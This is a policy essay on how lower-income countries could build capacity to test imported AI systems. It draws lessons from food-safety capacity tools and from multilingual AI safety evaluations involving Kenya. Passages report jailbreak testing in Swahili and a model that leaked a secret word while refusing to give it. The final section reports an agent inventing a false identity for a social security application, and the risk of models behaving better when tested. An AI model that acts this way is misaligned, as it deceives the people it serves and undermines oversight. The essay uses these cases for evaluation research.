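Despite their low cost, the 13 assessments are also weak evidence that a local agency could do such work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that it is cheap for them because they have already done several hundred audits and assessments. That experience is itself a form of capacity, so their record is good evidence only that an experienced firm can do the work in these countries when someone pays.

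Elsewhere, the paper calls state capacity "the binding constraint". A landslide warning, for instance, is only useful if someone can get it from a dashboard to a village. This is consistent with the paper's main claim if money buys audits faster than it builds institutions that can act on them, but then funding is only part of the problem.

Dias puts more weight on what lower-income states lack. Renting specialised processors from Google's cloud service costs from about US$500 to US$64,000 a month, depending on their power, and skilled people emigrate for better pay. Data protection law can also make testing more expensive. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to assess AI safety with methods that leave people's data on their own devices. Anonymising the data would have been far cheaper, but the law in Kenya and neighbouring countries did not allow it as a substitute.

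Developing countries may also fear diplomatic backlash. The EU has faced tariff threats over its AI Act, parts of which bind foreign companies. Dias expects that developing countries could face similar threats and would find them harder to withstand, especially if they depend on aid. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on the EU's experience, and Dias gives no example of a developing country threatened in this way over AI rules.

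The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A state that has good testers but is afraid to use them lacks demand rather than capacity. Money could also pay for much of what Dias lists, including processors and salaries. Dias accepts that market incentives are weak and that regulation is one of the main reasons anyone assesses AI at all. This overlap should not count as independent confirmation, though, because Dias thanks Galdon Clavell and a colleague at Eticas for contributing to the brief. The accounts still differ on whether a requirement with money attached would quickly produce competent local testers.

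Uganda's experience gives some support to both sides. Equipment for the government laboratory achieved little before the ban. The industry had a usable laboratory within months after it, but by bringing in a Belgian company that already knew how to run one. Kenya and Tanzania lost the same market in April 1999. The EU let Tanzania's own authority approve exporters again in 2000, Uganda's in 2001 and Kenya's in 2004, so a strong incentive did not by itself determine how fast a country could respond. Wealth doesn't explain the order either, since Kenya, the last to regain approval, was the only one of the three that was not a least developed country.

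A development funder could test this more cleanly in its AI projects. It would require and pay for independent testing in some projects, offer training and computing time without a requirement in others, and do both in the rest. If the requirement and payment worked nearly as well without the training and computing time, that would favour the Eticas account. If the money mostly went to foreign firms, or paid for local reports that outside reviewers judged to be poor, capacity would look more important. The projects without a requirement would show whether people use their training when nobody asks them to test. The funder would need to record who did each test and whether the supplier changed anything in response, because counting reports alone would make almost any requirement look successful.

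### Four possible sources of demand

The EU had a reason to refuse bad fish and the power to do it. With imported AI, patients and borrowers have a reason to refuse bad systems, but the power to do so lies mostly with institutions that may want the systems deployed.

| Source of demand | Who acts | What they can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public procurement | The ministry or agency that buys the system | The contract, or payment under it |
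| Funder conditions | Development banks, aid agencies and foundations | A grant or loan, or the next instalment |
| Sector regulation | Regulators of health products, banking and so on | Permission to sell or operate |
| Legal liability | People harmed, civil society groups and courts | The right to go on using the system, or money in damages |

Procurement is probably the easiest place to start requiring tests. A health ministry could refuse to pay for software that reads X-rays until it had passed a test on local images, and each large purchase would give local testers some work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect such contract terms to survive changes of government better than separate AI laws would.

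The ministry is the weak point, because officials who have announced a new system have a motive to set an easy test or keep quiet about a bad result. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a child-welfare system in a Latin American country, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. A contract signed before the test can reduce this risk by requiring publication of the results.

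A ministry also has less leverage when it gets an AI system free, because it has no payment to withhold. It can still decline to use the system, but that is harder to justify when it has no alternative. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a US$200 million partnership to help health, education and economic mobility programmes, including in low- and middle-income countries, with grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models.

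**Funders** can attach conditions to gifts as well as loans. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is between US$350 million and US$600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for the projects it finances, does not mention AI.

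Banks have used money in this way before. In 2003 a group of them adopted the Equator Principles, which require borrowers to assess a project's environmental and social impact. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say these rules and the World Bank's safeguards created a profession of assessors in developing countries. New AI programmes could try something similar before contracts are written. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting their joint AI initiative in five countries.

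But funders also want their projects to succeed, and they may waive a condition that delays a launch. An international funder prompted the unpublished child-welfare audit. A condition also lapses when the money runs out, and Uganda's controls reportedly weakened once the foreign inspectors stopped coming. If a funder accepts only well-known auditors, the work will go to foreign firms and build little local capacity. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want that capacity built and kept in the countries where the systems run.

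**Regulators** can reach systems that no public body buys or funds, but they have difficulty enforcing their rules. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring algorithms. Fewer than 5 percent of covered employers published one, even though the United States has far more auditors than most countries. The published audits reported acceptable results, but this is not very reassuring because the law requires audits to check overall ratios, and a system can pass on those while failing a particular group at a particular stage of hiring.

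A regulator can also grow too close to the companies it supervises. Ponte found that Uganda's fisheries department became more open to fish processors' commercial interests while working with them to regain access to the European market. With a large foreign AI supplier, the greater danger may be that it leaves or asks its own government to intervene.

**Courts** can give experts access to a system that outsiders could not otherwise examine. In Argentina, an upper-middle-income country, two civil society organisations challenged a facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. Experts examined the system on the court's orders and found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. In 2022 a judge declared its use unconstitutional. Amnesty International had no court order when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state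 of Telangana. The authorities denied it access, and it could publish only its methods and its findings on human rights.

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, however, and only if someone knows an AI system was involved. When the supplier is abroad, a court may be unable to get the evidence it needs. American law bars companies from giving the content of personal communications to foreign authorities unless a suitable treaty or agreement is in place, and Dias reports that this has already caused difficulties for courts in many countries. A court may find it easier to hold the local clinic or agency responsible. That would at least give the clinic or agency a reason to ask for test results before signing its next contract.

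## Deciding what to build first

A ministry that wants to test its AI systems and has a willing donor still has to choose where to start. It could collect local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, hire testers who speak the country's main languages, or train the officials who write contracts, but it probably can't afford all three. Agencies for food safety, animal health and plant health regularly face this kind of choice. They have tools for listing what they lack and a separate method for deciding what to pay for first.

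### Finding the gaps

When a member country asks for an assessment of its veterinary service, the World Organisation for Animal Health sends experts it has trained. They visit places such as laboratories and border posts, and rate several dozen competencies, including staffing, diagnosis and disease surveillance, on a five-level scale. In a later stage, called gap analysis, they help the government work out what improvements would cost.

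For plant health, the country's own plant protection organisation carries out most of the capacity evaluation. It answers detailed questions about its laws, pest surveillance, diagnosis and border inspection, usually with help from a trained facilitator. Facilitators have been so scarce that ministers in the Philippines and Côte d'Ivoire asked the STDF for US$721,099 to train more (IPPC, *Training of Phytosanitary Capacity Evaluation (PCE) Facilitators*, 2013). The government decides whether anyone else sees the findings (STDF, 2021).

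The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization created the tool for food control in 2019. It has 160 criteria in four groups, according to FAO's *Food safety and quality*. The groups cover resources, control activities, relations with businesses and consumers, and the use of science to improve the system. National staff can gather the evidence themselves. In Eritrea, a low-income country, officials trained in February 2025 to collect data for the tool nationwide (allAfrica's *Eritrea*).

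Outside experts make it easier to compare assessments across countries, and they have less reason to flatter an agency. Local staff know more about how the agency works and have to live with the conclusions, but they may rate it too kindly, or too harshly if they hope a bad result will attract money. Andersson advises asking whether there is money to act on the results and what the assessment is for, since a process meant to start reform at home differs from a quick survey meant to win a grant.

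### The workshop in Beijing

The Asia-Pacific workshop that Andersson rated shows how easily a diagnosis can stall. In November 2007, 20 people from nine economies spent five days in Beijing learning to use FAO's earlier guides to assessing food control. The economies ranged from Viet Nam, then a low-income country, to Chile, an upper-middle-income one. Participants learned to describe the present system and the desired one, identify the gap, and plan how to close it. The organisers hoped that each team would go home, assess its national system and write an action plan within six months, but they had no budget to help the teams do this.

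Six of the eight economies that answered a later questionnaire said they had done some kind of assessment, and seven said they had an action plan or intended to write one, according to STDF's *Assessing food safety capacity needs*. The outside evaluator asked for documents and found little to support these answers, according to a report for the STDF (2009). Malaysia had submitted a plan from 2002, five years before the workshop. Indonesia could not afford a national assessment and assessed only its drug and food agency. Papua New Guinea held its assessment workshop a year later with support from the World Health Organization, but had not finished its plan. Chile neither did an assessment nor wrote a plan, and its participants were mid-level officials with little authority to start a national process.

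The guides were most useful where officials were already trying to change something. Peru had set up a commission to draft a food safety law, and its team extended a planned workshop so that participants could use the FAO guide. Participants said this helped settle which institution would do what. Thailand also had a national committee working on food control. Elsewhere, governments' letters of support mentioned neither a national assessment nor a plan, so those governments may not have realised what they were agreeing to.

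The method also gave little help in choosing between needs. The workshop relied heavily on listing strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. One participant liked the exercise but found it "hard to make conclusions/decisions based only on this".

### Ranking the gaps

Prioritizing SPS Investments for Market Access (P-IMA) is a method for deciding which SPS investments to make first. The STDF and its partners developed it after officials asked for help at a 2009 workshop, and tried it in Mozambique, Zambia and Viet Nam. STDF's *Evidence-based approach to Prioritize SPS Investments for Market Access (P-IMA)* (2023) stresses that the method is meant to complement tools that measure capacity and does not measure capacity itself.

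Officials, businesses, donors and others begin by collecting existing evidence, including capacity assessments and records of rejected shipments. They agree on a list of possible investments, the criteria for comparing them, and the weight each criterion should have. A working group then fills in a card for each investment with its costs and likely effects, and software ranks the investments. Finally, the participants discuss the results and correct them where they have better information. The analysts also produce one ranking with equal weights and another that uses only the cost and trade criteria, so people can see how much the order depends on the weights.

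Madagascar, a low-income country, used P-IMA in 2018 and 2019 with a US$50,000 grant from the STDF. It had already completed a plant health assessment. Samb (2019), in *Using the STDF’s P-IMA framework to identify and prioritise keys Phytosanitary investments*, reports that the assessment led to a ten-year plan costing US$27.5 million, far more than the country could raise. Samb, the consultant who ran the exercise, worked with the authorities for plants, livestock and fisheries and with private companies. They settled on 16 possible investments and 12 criteria. The weights appear in STDF's *Etablissement de priorités en matière d’investissements dans le domaine SPS* (2019):

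| Criteria | Weight out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Value and variety of exports | 28 |
| Start-up cost (13), running cost (7), difficulty (4) and durability (2) | 26 |
| Poverty, local food security and vulnerable groups | 25 |
| Farm and fishery productivity (11), public health at home (5) and local environment (5) | 21 |

Exports therefore counted more than five times as much as the health of people in Madagascar. This is understandable, since the method's name includes "market access". But giving health a higher weight would not have changed much, because 12 of the investments had the same small positive health score and the other four scored zero. Three of those four were among the six top priorities: monitoring eels, preventing disease in shrimp, and controlling plant pests. The participants had also limited the outcome when they drew up the list. Thirteen of the 16 investment titles named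 a foreign market, so no choice of weights could have put, for example, the safety of milk sold in Malagasy towns at the top.

The eel programme did well because it needed only US$9,480 to start and US$34,676 in running costs, and the working group expected it to bring in US$2 million of exports. A laboratory for pesticide residues needed about US$1.4 million to start and had expected export benefits of US$850,000, and it did not make the top six. The top six stayed almost the same when the analysts counted only cost and trade, but the rankings lower down changed more. Accreditation of the national laboratory for testing heavy metals fell from the middle of the list to the bottom.

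The numbers are not very reliable. Samb says the plant protection team struggled to separate start-up costs from running costs and to estimate effects on trade, health and the environment. Durability had a weight of only 2, and the participants' scores suggested it was hardly a problem, but the STDF report points out that most of the investments had running costs and no clear source of money to cover them.

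### What was funded

After the exercise, COLEACP, an organisation that supports fruit and vegetable exporters with EU money, agreed to provide about US$110,000 to control pests in Madagascar's exports to the EU. That was about 6 percent of the US$1.7 million the working group had estimated it would cost to start this work, one of the six priorities. The main pepper exporter also agreed to help pay for monitoring false codling moth, a fruit pest.

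Samb credits P-IMA with helping to raise this money, and it may have. But pepper exports to the EU had stopped at the end of August 2019, as new EU rules on the moth were about to take effect. The exporter, much like the owners of the Ugandan fish factories, had a strong reason to pay even without a ranking.

Karen Iles, an independent consultant, reviewed P-IMA's use in several countries for the STDF (2023). The 15 analyses she examined produced 73 priorities. Organisations took 42 of them forward, though putting a priority into a strategy or funding proposal was enough to count. The US$110,000 in Madagascar was the only sum she could find for the STDF-supported analyses. One organisation that used P-IMA without STDF support reported raising US$2.7 million.

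Belize, a middle-income country, had a clearer success. The analysis showed that the government had underestimated the cost of controlling two cattle diseases. Mexico's government, private vets and a regional donor helped to cover the shortfall, and Belize began to export live cattle to Mexico.

P-IMA also made decisions more open. Participants gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for transparency and accountability, and some said earlier decisions had depended on who argued best. They may have rated their own work generously, but it is still useful for a finance ministry to see why, for example, a laboratory ranked below an eel programme.

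The claims about economic returns deserve less trust. Iles reports a cost of US$34.6 million for 49 priorities and US$4.2 billion in resulting exports, or more than US$120 for every dollar spent. The participants made these projections themselves, and checking them was outside the scope of her review. The report also gives the cost as 8 percent of the exports, but its figures work out to 0.8 percent.

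Nobody had updated any of the analyses by 2023, although the participants in Madagascar had promised to keep theirs under review. Countries still depended on two international experts to run the method. Only five of the 15 reports referred to a capacity assessment or a broader study of the country's trade. Some countries had no recent assessment, and in others the working groups could not obtain it, even though government officials took part. For AI, a ranking could be out of date within a year, so a method that officials can repeat without a consultant would be more useful than a sophisticated one.

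### A hypothetical choice for AI

Suppose a lower-income country can afford only one new team to oversee AI. It could create a local-language testing team, which would write test questions with native speakers and check whether systems such as health chatbots give safe answers. Or it could create a procurement audit unit, which would put testing and inspection rights into government contracts and examine systems after purchase. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a high score for cost means the option is cheap.

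| Criterion | Local-language testing team | Procurement audit unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm reduced | 5 | 4 |
| Set-up cost | 3 | 4 |
| Running cost | 2 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 3 | 3 |
| **Total with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2** | **3.6** | **3.8** |
| **Total with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1** | **4.3** | **3.9** |

Each option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With a weight of 0.4 on harm, the testing team gets 2.0 for harm, 0.6 for set-up cost, 0.4 for running cost and 0.6 for feasibility, for a total of 3.6. The audit unit scores 0.2 higher, but raising the weight on harm to 0.7 puts the testing team ahead by 0.4. If the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, the options tie when harm has a weight of 0.5.

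More data could improve the scores, but it can't show whether harm should count for 40 percent or 70 percent. That is a political choice about how much money to give up for how much protection, and a finance minister and a patient who speaks a minority language might reasonably disagree. The harm score also hides a choice about whose harm matters, since the testing team might prevent serious harm to a few people and the audit unit might prevent minor harm to many.

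The people who set the weights should include some who will live with the results. They should settle the weights before they see the ranking, because otherwise an official who already prefers the audit unit can adjust them until it wins. The government should also publish the ranking under several sets of weights, as P-IMA's analysts do. If one option ranks first under all of them, there is no need to argue about the exact weights.

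A weighted total can also let a high score for harm make up for a running cost the state cannot pay, so it would be better to rule out unaffordable options before scoring. The method also treats the options as independent, but the testing team needs someone who can make suppliers respond to its findings, and the audit unit needs tests to write into its contracts. Two testers and one contract specialist might therefore achieve more than either full team.

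### What AI assessments measure

The best-known diagnostic for AI is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published in 2023. It is meant to help governments apply UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Assessors answer questions about a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, then write a report with recommendations. They do not have to test or inspect any AI system in use. UNESCO has a separate tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, for examining a particular system.

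The lack of inspection is not in itself a fault, since a capacity assessment for food control does not test food either. The more important difference is that the veterinary experts ask whether a particular service can do particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, while UNESCO's assessors look at a whole country's preparation for AI, of which oversight is only a part. After the Beijing workshop, it would also be worth checking, a year or two after each UNESCO report, whether any agency had received a budget or tested a system because of the report.

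The UN's scientific panel on AI has considered which capabilities matter. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026. The panel's mandate includes informing efforts to build AI capacity, according to South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. In its first report, the panel warned that poorer countries might be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). It also found that governments and others had produced more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI but had rarely tested whether these worked.

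The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the panel's November 2026 brief, reports that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. Counting processors, models and trained people is an incomplete measure of capacity, because countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI. The panel found large gaps in performance in many under-represented languages. In some languages with little training data, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily. The panel recommends no single path, and regards test sets written with native speakers as a way for countries to check systems for themselves.

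These findings would support giving the local-language testing team a high score for harm reduced. The emphasis on institutions also gives some support to the audit unit. But the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so governments still have to choose the weights.

Trying to oversee one system might be a cheaper way to find gaps in capacity. A health ministry could take the X-ray software it already uses and give a small team three months to test it. The team would record each obstacle, such as missing diagnoses, a contract that forbids testing, or a supplier that ignores the results. This would reveal gaps that a questionnaire could miss, and if it went well the ministry would also have a test result. One system can't represent a whole government, though, and an agency that volunteers will probably offer the system it is least worried about. An outside body, such as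 the national audit office, should therefore choose the system.

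## Testing an imported AI model

A system that answers questions in ordinary language is harder to test than X-ray software. Suppose the same health ministry wants to offer pregnant women a chatbot that replies to text messages in Swahili and English. A local firm has built it on a foreign model, whose developer has published results mostly from tests in English. The ministry's testing team has to find out how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili, and whether it does so more often than in English.

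A model's English results are a poor guide to how well it works in African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared several models on seven tasks, such as reading comprehension and mathematics, in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages, but the gap varied by language. Google's Gemini 2.0, for example, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but did relatively poorly in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 is now an old model, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

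*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 matched pairs of English and Swahili prompts and found that bias changed form from one language to the other. A model that does well on an English bias test could therefore produce stereotypes in Swahili that the test did not cover.

### Defining the use and the harm

The team starts by writing down who will use the chatbot, what they will use it for, and which answers count as failures. Telling a woman with heavy bleeding to wait until morning is a failure, and so is giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Replying in English to a question in Swahili is usually less serious, so the team should count it separately. Before seeing any results, the team should also decide what rate of dangerous answers the ministry would accept.

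Local knowledge matters when testing an imported model. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that what counts as harmful depends on local regulations, infrastructure and social norms. For example, advice to call an ambulance may be useless in a district without ambulances.

Definitions that look clear can turn out to be vague when people apply them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from several countries, including Kenya. The South Korean reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable, and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. A testing team can catch such problems early by having two people separately grade the same 50 answers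 and then rewrite the definitions wherever they disagree.

### Writing the questions

Translating an English set is the cheapest way to get questions, but some of them won't suit the new language or country. In the joint test, translators had instructions to leave personal names unchanged, which put English names into sentences in other languages. One question was about violating the copyright of a poem by T. S. Eliot. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that his copyright had already expired in Canada.

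Adapting a test properly takes much longer. The bias test that Dias found lacking in India gives a model a short description of a situation and asks a question about the people in it. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the model should reply "Unknown", and choosing the person who fits a stereotype counts as bias. According to Dias, the Indian testers reviewed each question template, removing or changing some and adding others. Annotators then checked that the templates made sense in India. The testers machine-translated them into seven Indian languages, had people verify the translations, and developed new measures of bias, all before running an experiment.

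The resulting benchmark, *BharatBBQ* (2025), covers 13 dimensions of identity, including caste and region, and has more than 49,000 examples in each of eight languages. Its developers tested five families of open models, which showed significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English. A ministry needs far fewer examples. Testers also learn less from many questions built from the same template than from the same number of unrelated ones.

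For the chatbot, a better source would be the questions women already ask midwives and telephone helplines, with names and other identifying details removed. Native speakers from different regions could rewrite them the way people type, with spelling mistakes and English words mixed in. Midwives would list what a safe answer must contain.

The team could also ask the public to look for weaknesses. For the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, which the mobile industry association GSMA supported, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make AI models misbehave, and the organisers kept 4,216, about a tenth. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that the benchmark came out on 29 July 2026 and covers eight African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. A crowd will think of attacks that a small team would miss, but somebody has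 to check them all. The team also can't use a collection of attacks to measure how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

Written questions do not suit every language. Researchers from a laboratory in Mali, a low-income country, explain in the proceedings of the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026) that few Bambara speakers can write the language, and that writing it is slow even for those who can. A Bambara chatbot would need to work by voice, so its test would need spoken questions. Atnafu Tonja reported in a talk at the same workshop that current models could not process speech in the 15 African languages in the Afri-MCQA benchmark.

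### Getting access to the model

A team can test a model through a paid interface, which sends each question to the supplier's servers and returns an answer. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its parameters, the team can instead download it and run it on its own machines.

| | Paid interface | Open-weight model run locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models available | Most leading models | Only those with published parameters |
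| What the team can examine | Questions and answers | The model's internal workings as well |
| Main cost | A fee for the text processed | Processors, and someone who can run them |
| Version | The supplier can change or withdraw it | Stays the same until the team replaces it |
| Test questions | Pass through the supplier's servers | Stay with the team |

Suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a word or only part of one. Most models split text in African languages into more tokens than equivalent English text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared model families and found that Swahili took 1.3 to 2.0 times as many tokens as English, and Amharic 2.5 to 9.7 times as many. Testing a model on the same questions can therefore cost several times as much in Amharic as in English.

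Some developers give researchers free credits, but these are an unreliable basis for regular testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and the access programmes they relied on. None of the programmes renewed long-term access automatically, and none of the commercial ones made public its rules on what researchers may publish. The team behind one benchmark in six African languages tested OpenAI's models with credits from OpenAI, and several of its members worked for the company. OpenAI could have ended the access at any time, although its involvement does not mean that the results were wrong. A ministry is in a stronger position if its contract for the chatbot includes access for testing.

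Running a model locally avoids this dependence, but this helps only if the chatbot uses that model. Suppliers often compress a model to fit on a smaller machine, which can change its answers, and they also add instructions and filters. The team should ask for a test copy of the finished chatbot and written confirmation of the underlying model's version. If it also tests the underlying model on its own, it can see whether a dangerous answer comes from the foreign developer's model or from what the local firm has added.

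### The joint test with Kenya

The joint test took place in the months before February 2025. Vij and colleagues report on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 questions per language, although translators completed only part of it for some languages. In the full set, 251 questions were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

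Singapore's AI safety institute ran the models in all ten languages. A third model graded the answers, and then people from each participating institute reviewed the grades in the languages they knew. Kenya's institute graded the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

On average across languages, the human reviewers accepted 85.1 percent of the answers from one model and 73.7 percent from the other, but the results do not show which model was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. Privacy was an exception, with English about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and about 14 percent below it for the other.

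The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, depending on the type of harm. Swahili was also one of three languages in which at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking questions acceptably. The difference between models may be the more useful finding for a ministry, because the ministry can choose another model.

The Kenyan reviewers found problems that a single score would hide. Some answers mixed Swahili and English, and others repeated the question. One answer described some steps of an illegal act before mentioning that it was illegal. Another contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself.

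A follow-up in July 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which mentioned the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and its mobile money service M-Pesa. The Hindi translators replaced these names with Airtel and Airtel Money.

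In Swahili, one agent passed 51 percent of the tasks and the other 20 percent. Together they passed 35 percent, compared with about 40 percent in English. This five-point difference means little with so few tasks, and Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. Not every failure was harmful. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work out how to do it, which happened in about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. More worryingly, the two agents passed only 23 percent of the openly malicious tasks in Swahili, where passing required them to refuse.

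### Grading the answers

An AI grader can mark thousands of answers in a day, but its accuracy varies by language. In the first exercise, the AI grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, and Telugu, at 15.0 percent. In Swahili it was 5 percent or less.

The Japanese team mentions that human reviewers could see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them. This may make the Swahili grading look better than it was. In the follow-up, the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet, and reviewers disagreed with one AI grader about 38 percent of the time in Swahili and with the other about 42 percent. The tasks were also harder to judge and the models were different, so the separate sheet can't explain the whole increase.

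An AI grader that agrees with people most of the time can still give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 40 of them are dangerous, a true failure rate of 4 percent. The grader catches 80 percent of the dangerous answers, which is 32, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 960 sound answers, which is 48. It therefore flags 80 answers and reports a failure rate of 8 percent, twice the true rate, even though it grades 944 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The false alarms outnumber the real failures because the chatbot gives far more sound answers than dangerous ones.

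If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 percent. The team has to measure the two error rates itself, in each language, by having native speakers grade a sample without seeing the AI's verdict. The AI grader can also be too lenient. In the Japanese part of the joint test, people found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model, and the AI grader caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never flagged an answer that people had accepted. Its verdicts alone would have put the two models' failure rates at about 10 and 3 percent, compared with about 20 and 7.5 percent under human grading.

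For a test of a few hundred questions, it is simplest to have people grade every answer. An AI grader becomes more useful when the team repeats the test many times and already knows what mistakes the grader makes.

### How many questions

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 4 percent in English and 8 percent in Swahili. With only a few questions, luck could easily hide this difference or produce one that isn't real. Statisticians usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and ask for 80 percent power, which is a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of questions needed in each language is then roughly

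n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last is the square of the difference to detect, so halving that difference would require about four times as many questions. If the ministry only wants to know whether the Swahili rate is above a fixed limit of 4 percent, the team needs about 235 questions in Swahili and none in English.

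The 699 questions in the joint test were enough for an overall comparison of this kind, but each category had far fewer. With 100 questions per language, a team would detect the difference between rates of 4 and 8 percent only about 22 percent of the time.

A poor grader increases the number of questions needed to detect a gap between languages. The AI grader in the example above would produce figures of 8 percent for English and 11 percent for Swahili, so the gap would be three points instead of four, and noisier. The team would need about 1,500 questions per language to detect it.

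These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, so ten versions of the same question about bleeding do not count as ten questions. Putting the same questions in both languages usually reduces the number needed, because hard questions are hard in both. The team should also ask each question several times, since a model can give a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time, but these repeats can't replace new questions. Both joint tests relied mainly on a single run per language.

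A larger question set makes it easier to tell models apart. In 2026, NileAGI, which works on AI for places with slow or expensive internet, tested eight small open models on 2,569 multiple-choice questions from the school subject of Swahili. The best, Gemma 4 E4B, answered 54.8 percent correctly, compared with about 22 percent expected from random guessing. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the choice of questions, was 52.8 to 56.7 percent. The second-best model scored 50.3 percent, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking is much less certain for the youngest school grade, which had only 66 questions.

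Multiple choice also avoids the problem of grading, since each answer is either right or wrong. But a model that does well on grammar exercises may still give unsafe advice about a pregnancy, so such a test could at most help the firm rule out models with weak Swahili. NileAGI also gave some models a different style of prompt, and can't tell how much of one model's 15-point lead over a similar one came from the difference in prompts.

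### Reporting the results and testing again

The report to the ministry should give the number and rate of failures for each type of harm and each language, with a confidence interval for the rate. For example, if 44 of 550 Swahili answers are dangerous, the rate is 8 percent and the interval is about 6 to 11 percent. The report should also list the chatbot's version, the date, the settings, who graded the answers and how often they disagreed. It should count answers that make no sense separately. In the joint test, reviewers began to mark some unclear cases "not applicable" because neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" fitted.

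A few dangerous answers, translated and explained, will probably persuade officials more than the percentages. But the team should not publish all its questions. A developer could train a model on them, either deliberately or accidentally while collecting text from the web, and the next test would then partly measure what the model had memorized. NileAGI published its questions and acknowledges it has not checked whether the models had already seen them. It plans to keep part of a future set private.

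The team should run the test again after every update, ideally before the new version reaches the public. It should also run a shorter test every month or so in case the supplier has changed something without notice. A fall in the failure rate from 8 to 6 percent after an update may be due to chance, so the team should check which questions had different results as well as the totals. It should replace some questions each time but keep enough of the old ones to compare versions of the model.

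### What such a team cannot easily test

A small national team would find it hard to establish whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. It would need specialists who know the dangerous steps and a secure place to keep the answers. Ideally, it would also have a version of the model without its safeguards, which for a closed model only the developer can provide. The scale of testing is another difficulty. In the cybersecurity part of the first joint exercise, the United Kingdom ran most of the tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports more than 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks.

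A failed attempt would also prove little, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. For these dangers, most countries will have to rely largely on tests done elsewhere. They can add to those tests by checking whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili.

Adan and colleagues found no record that any of the African projects had access to a closed model's internal workings, or to the model before its release. Their results therefore came too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model, but a ministry could still use such results to decide whether to buy it.

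Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in English for one agent, and five for the other, in which the agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. A model could also behave better in a test than with the public, which would be more dangerous for a ministry that relies on the result.

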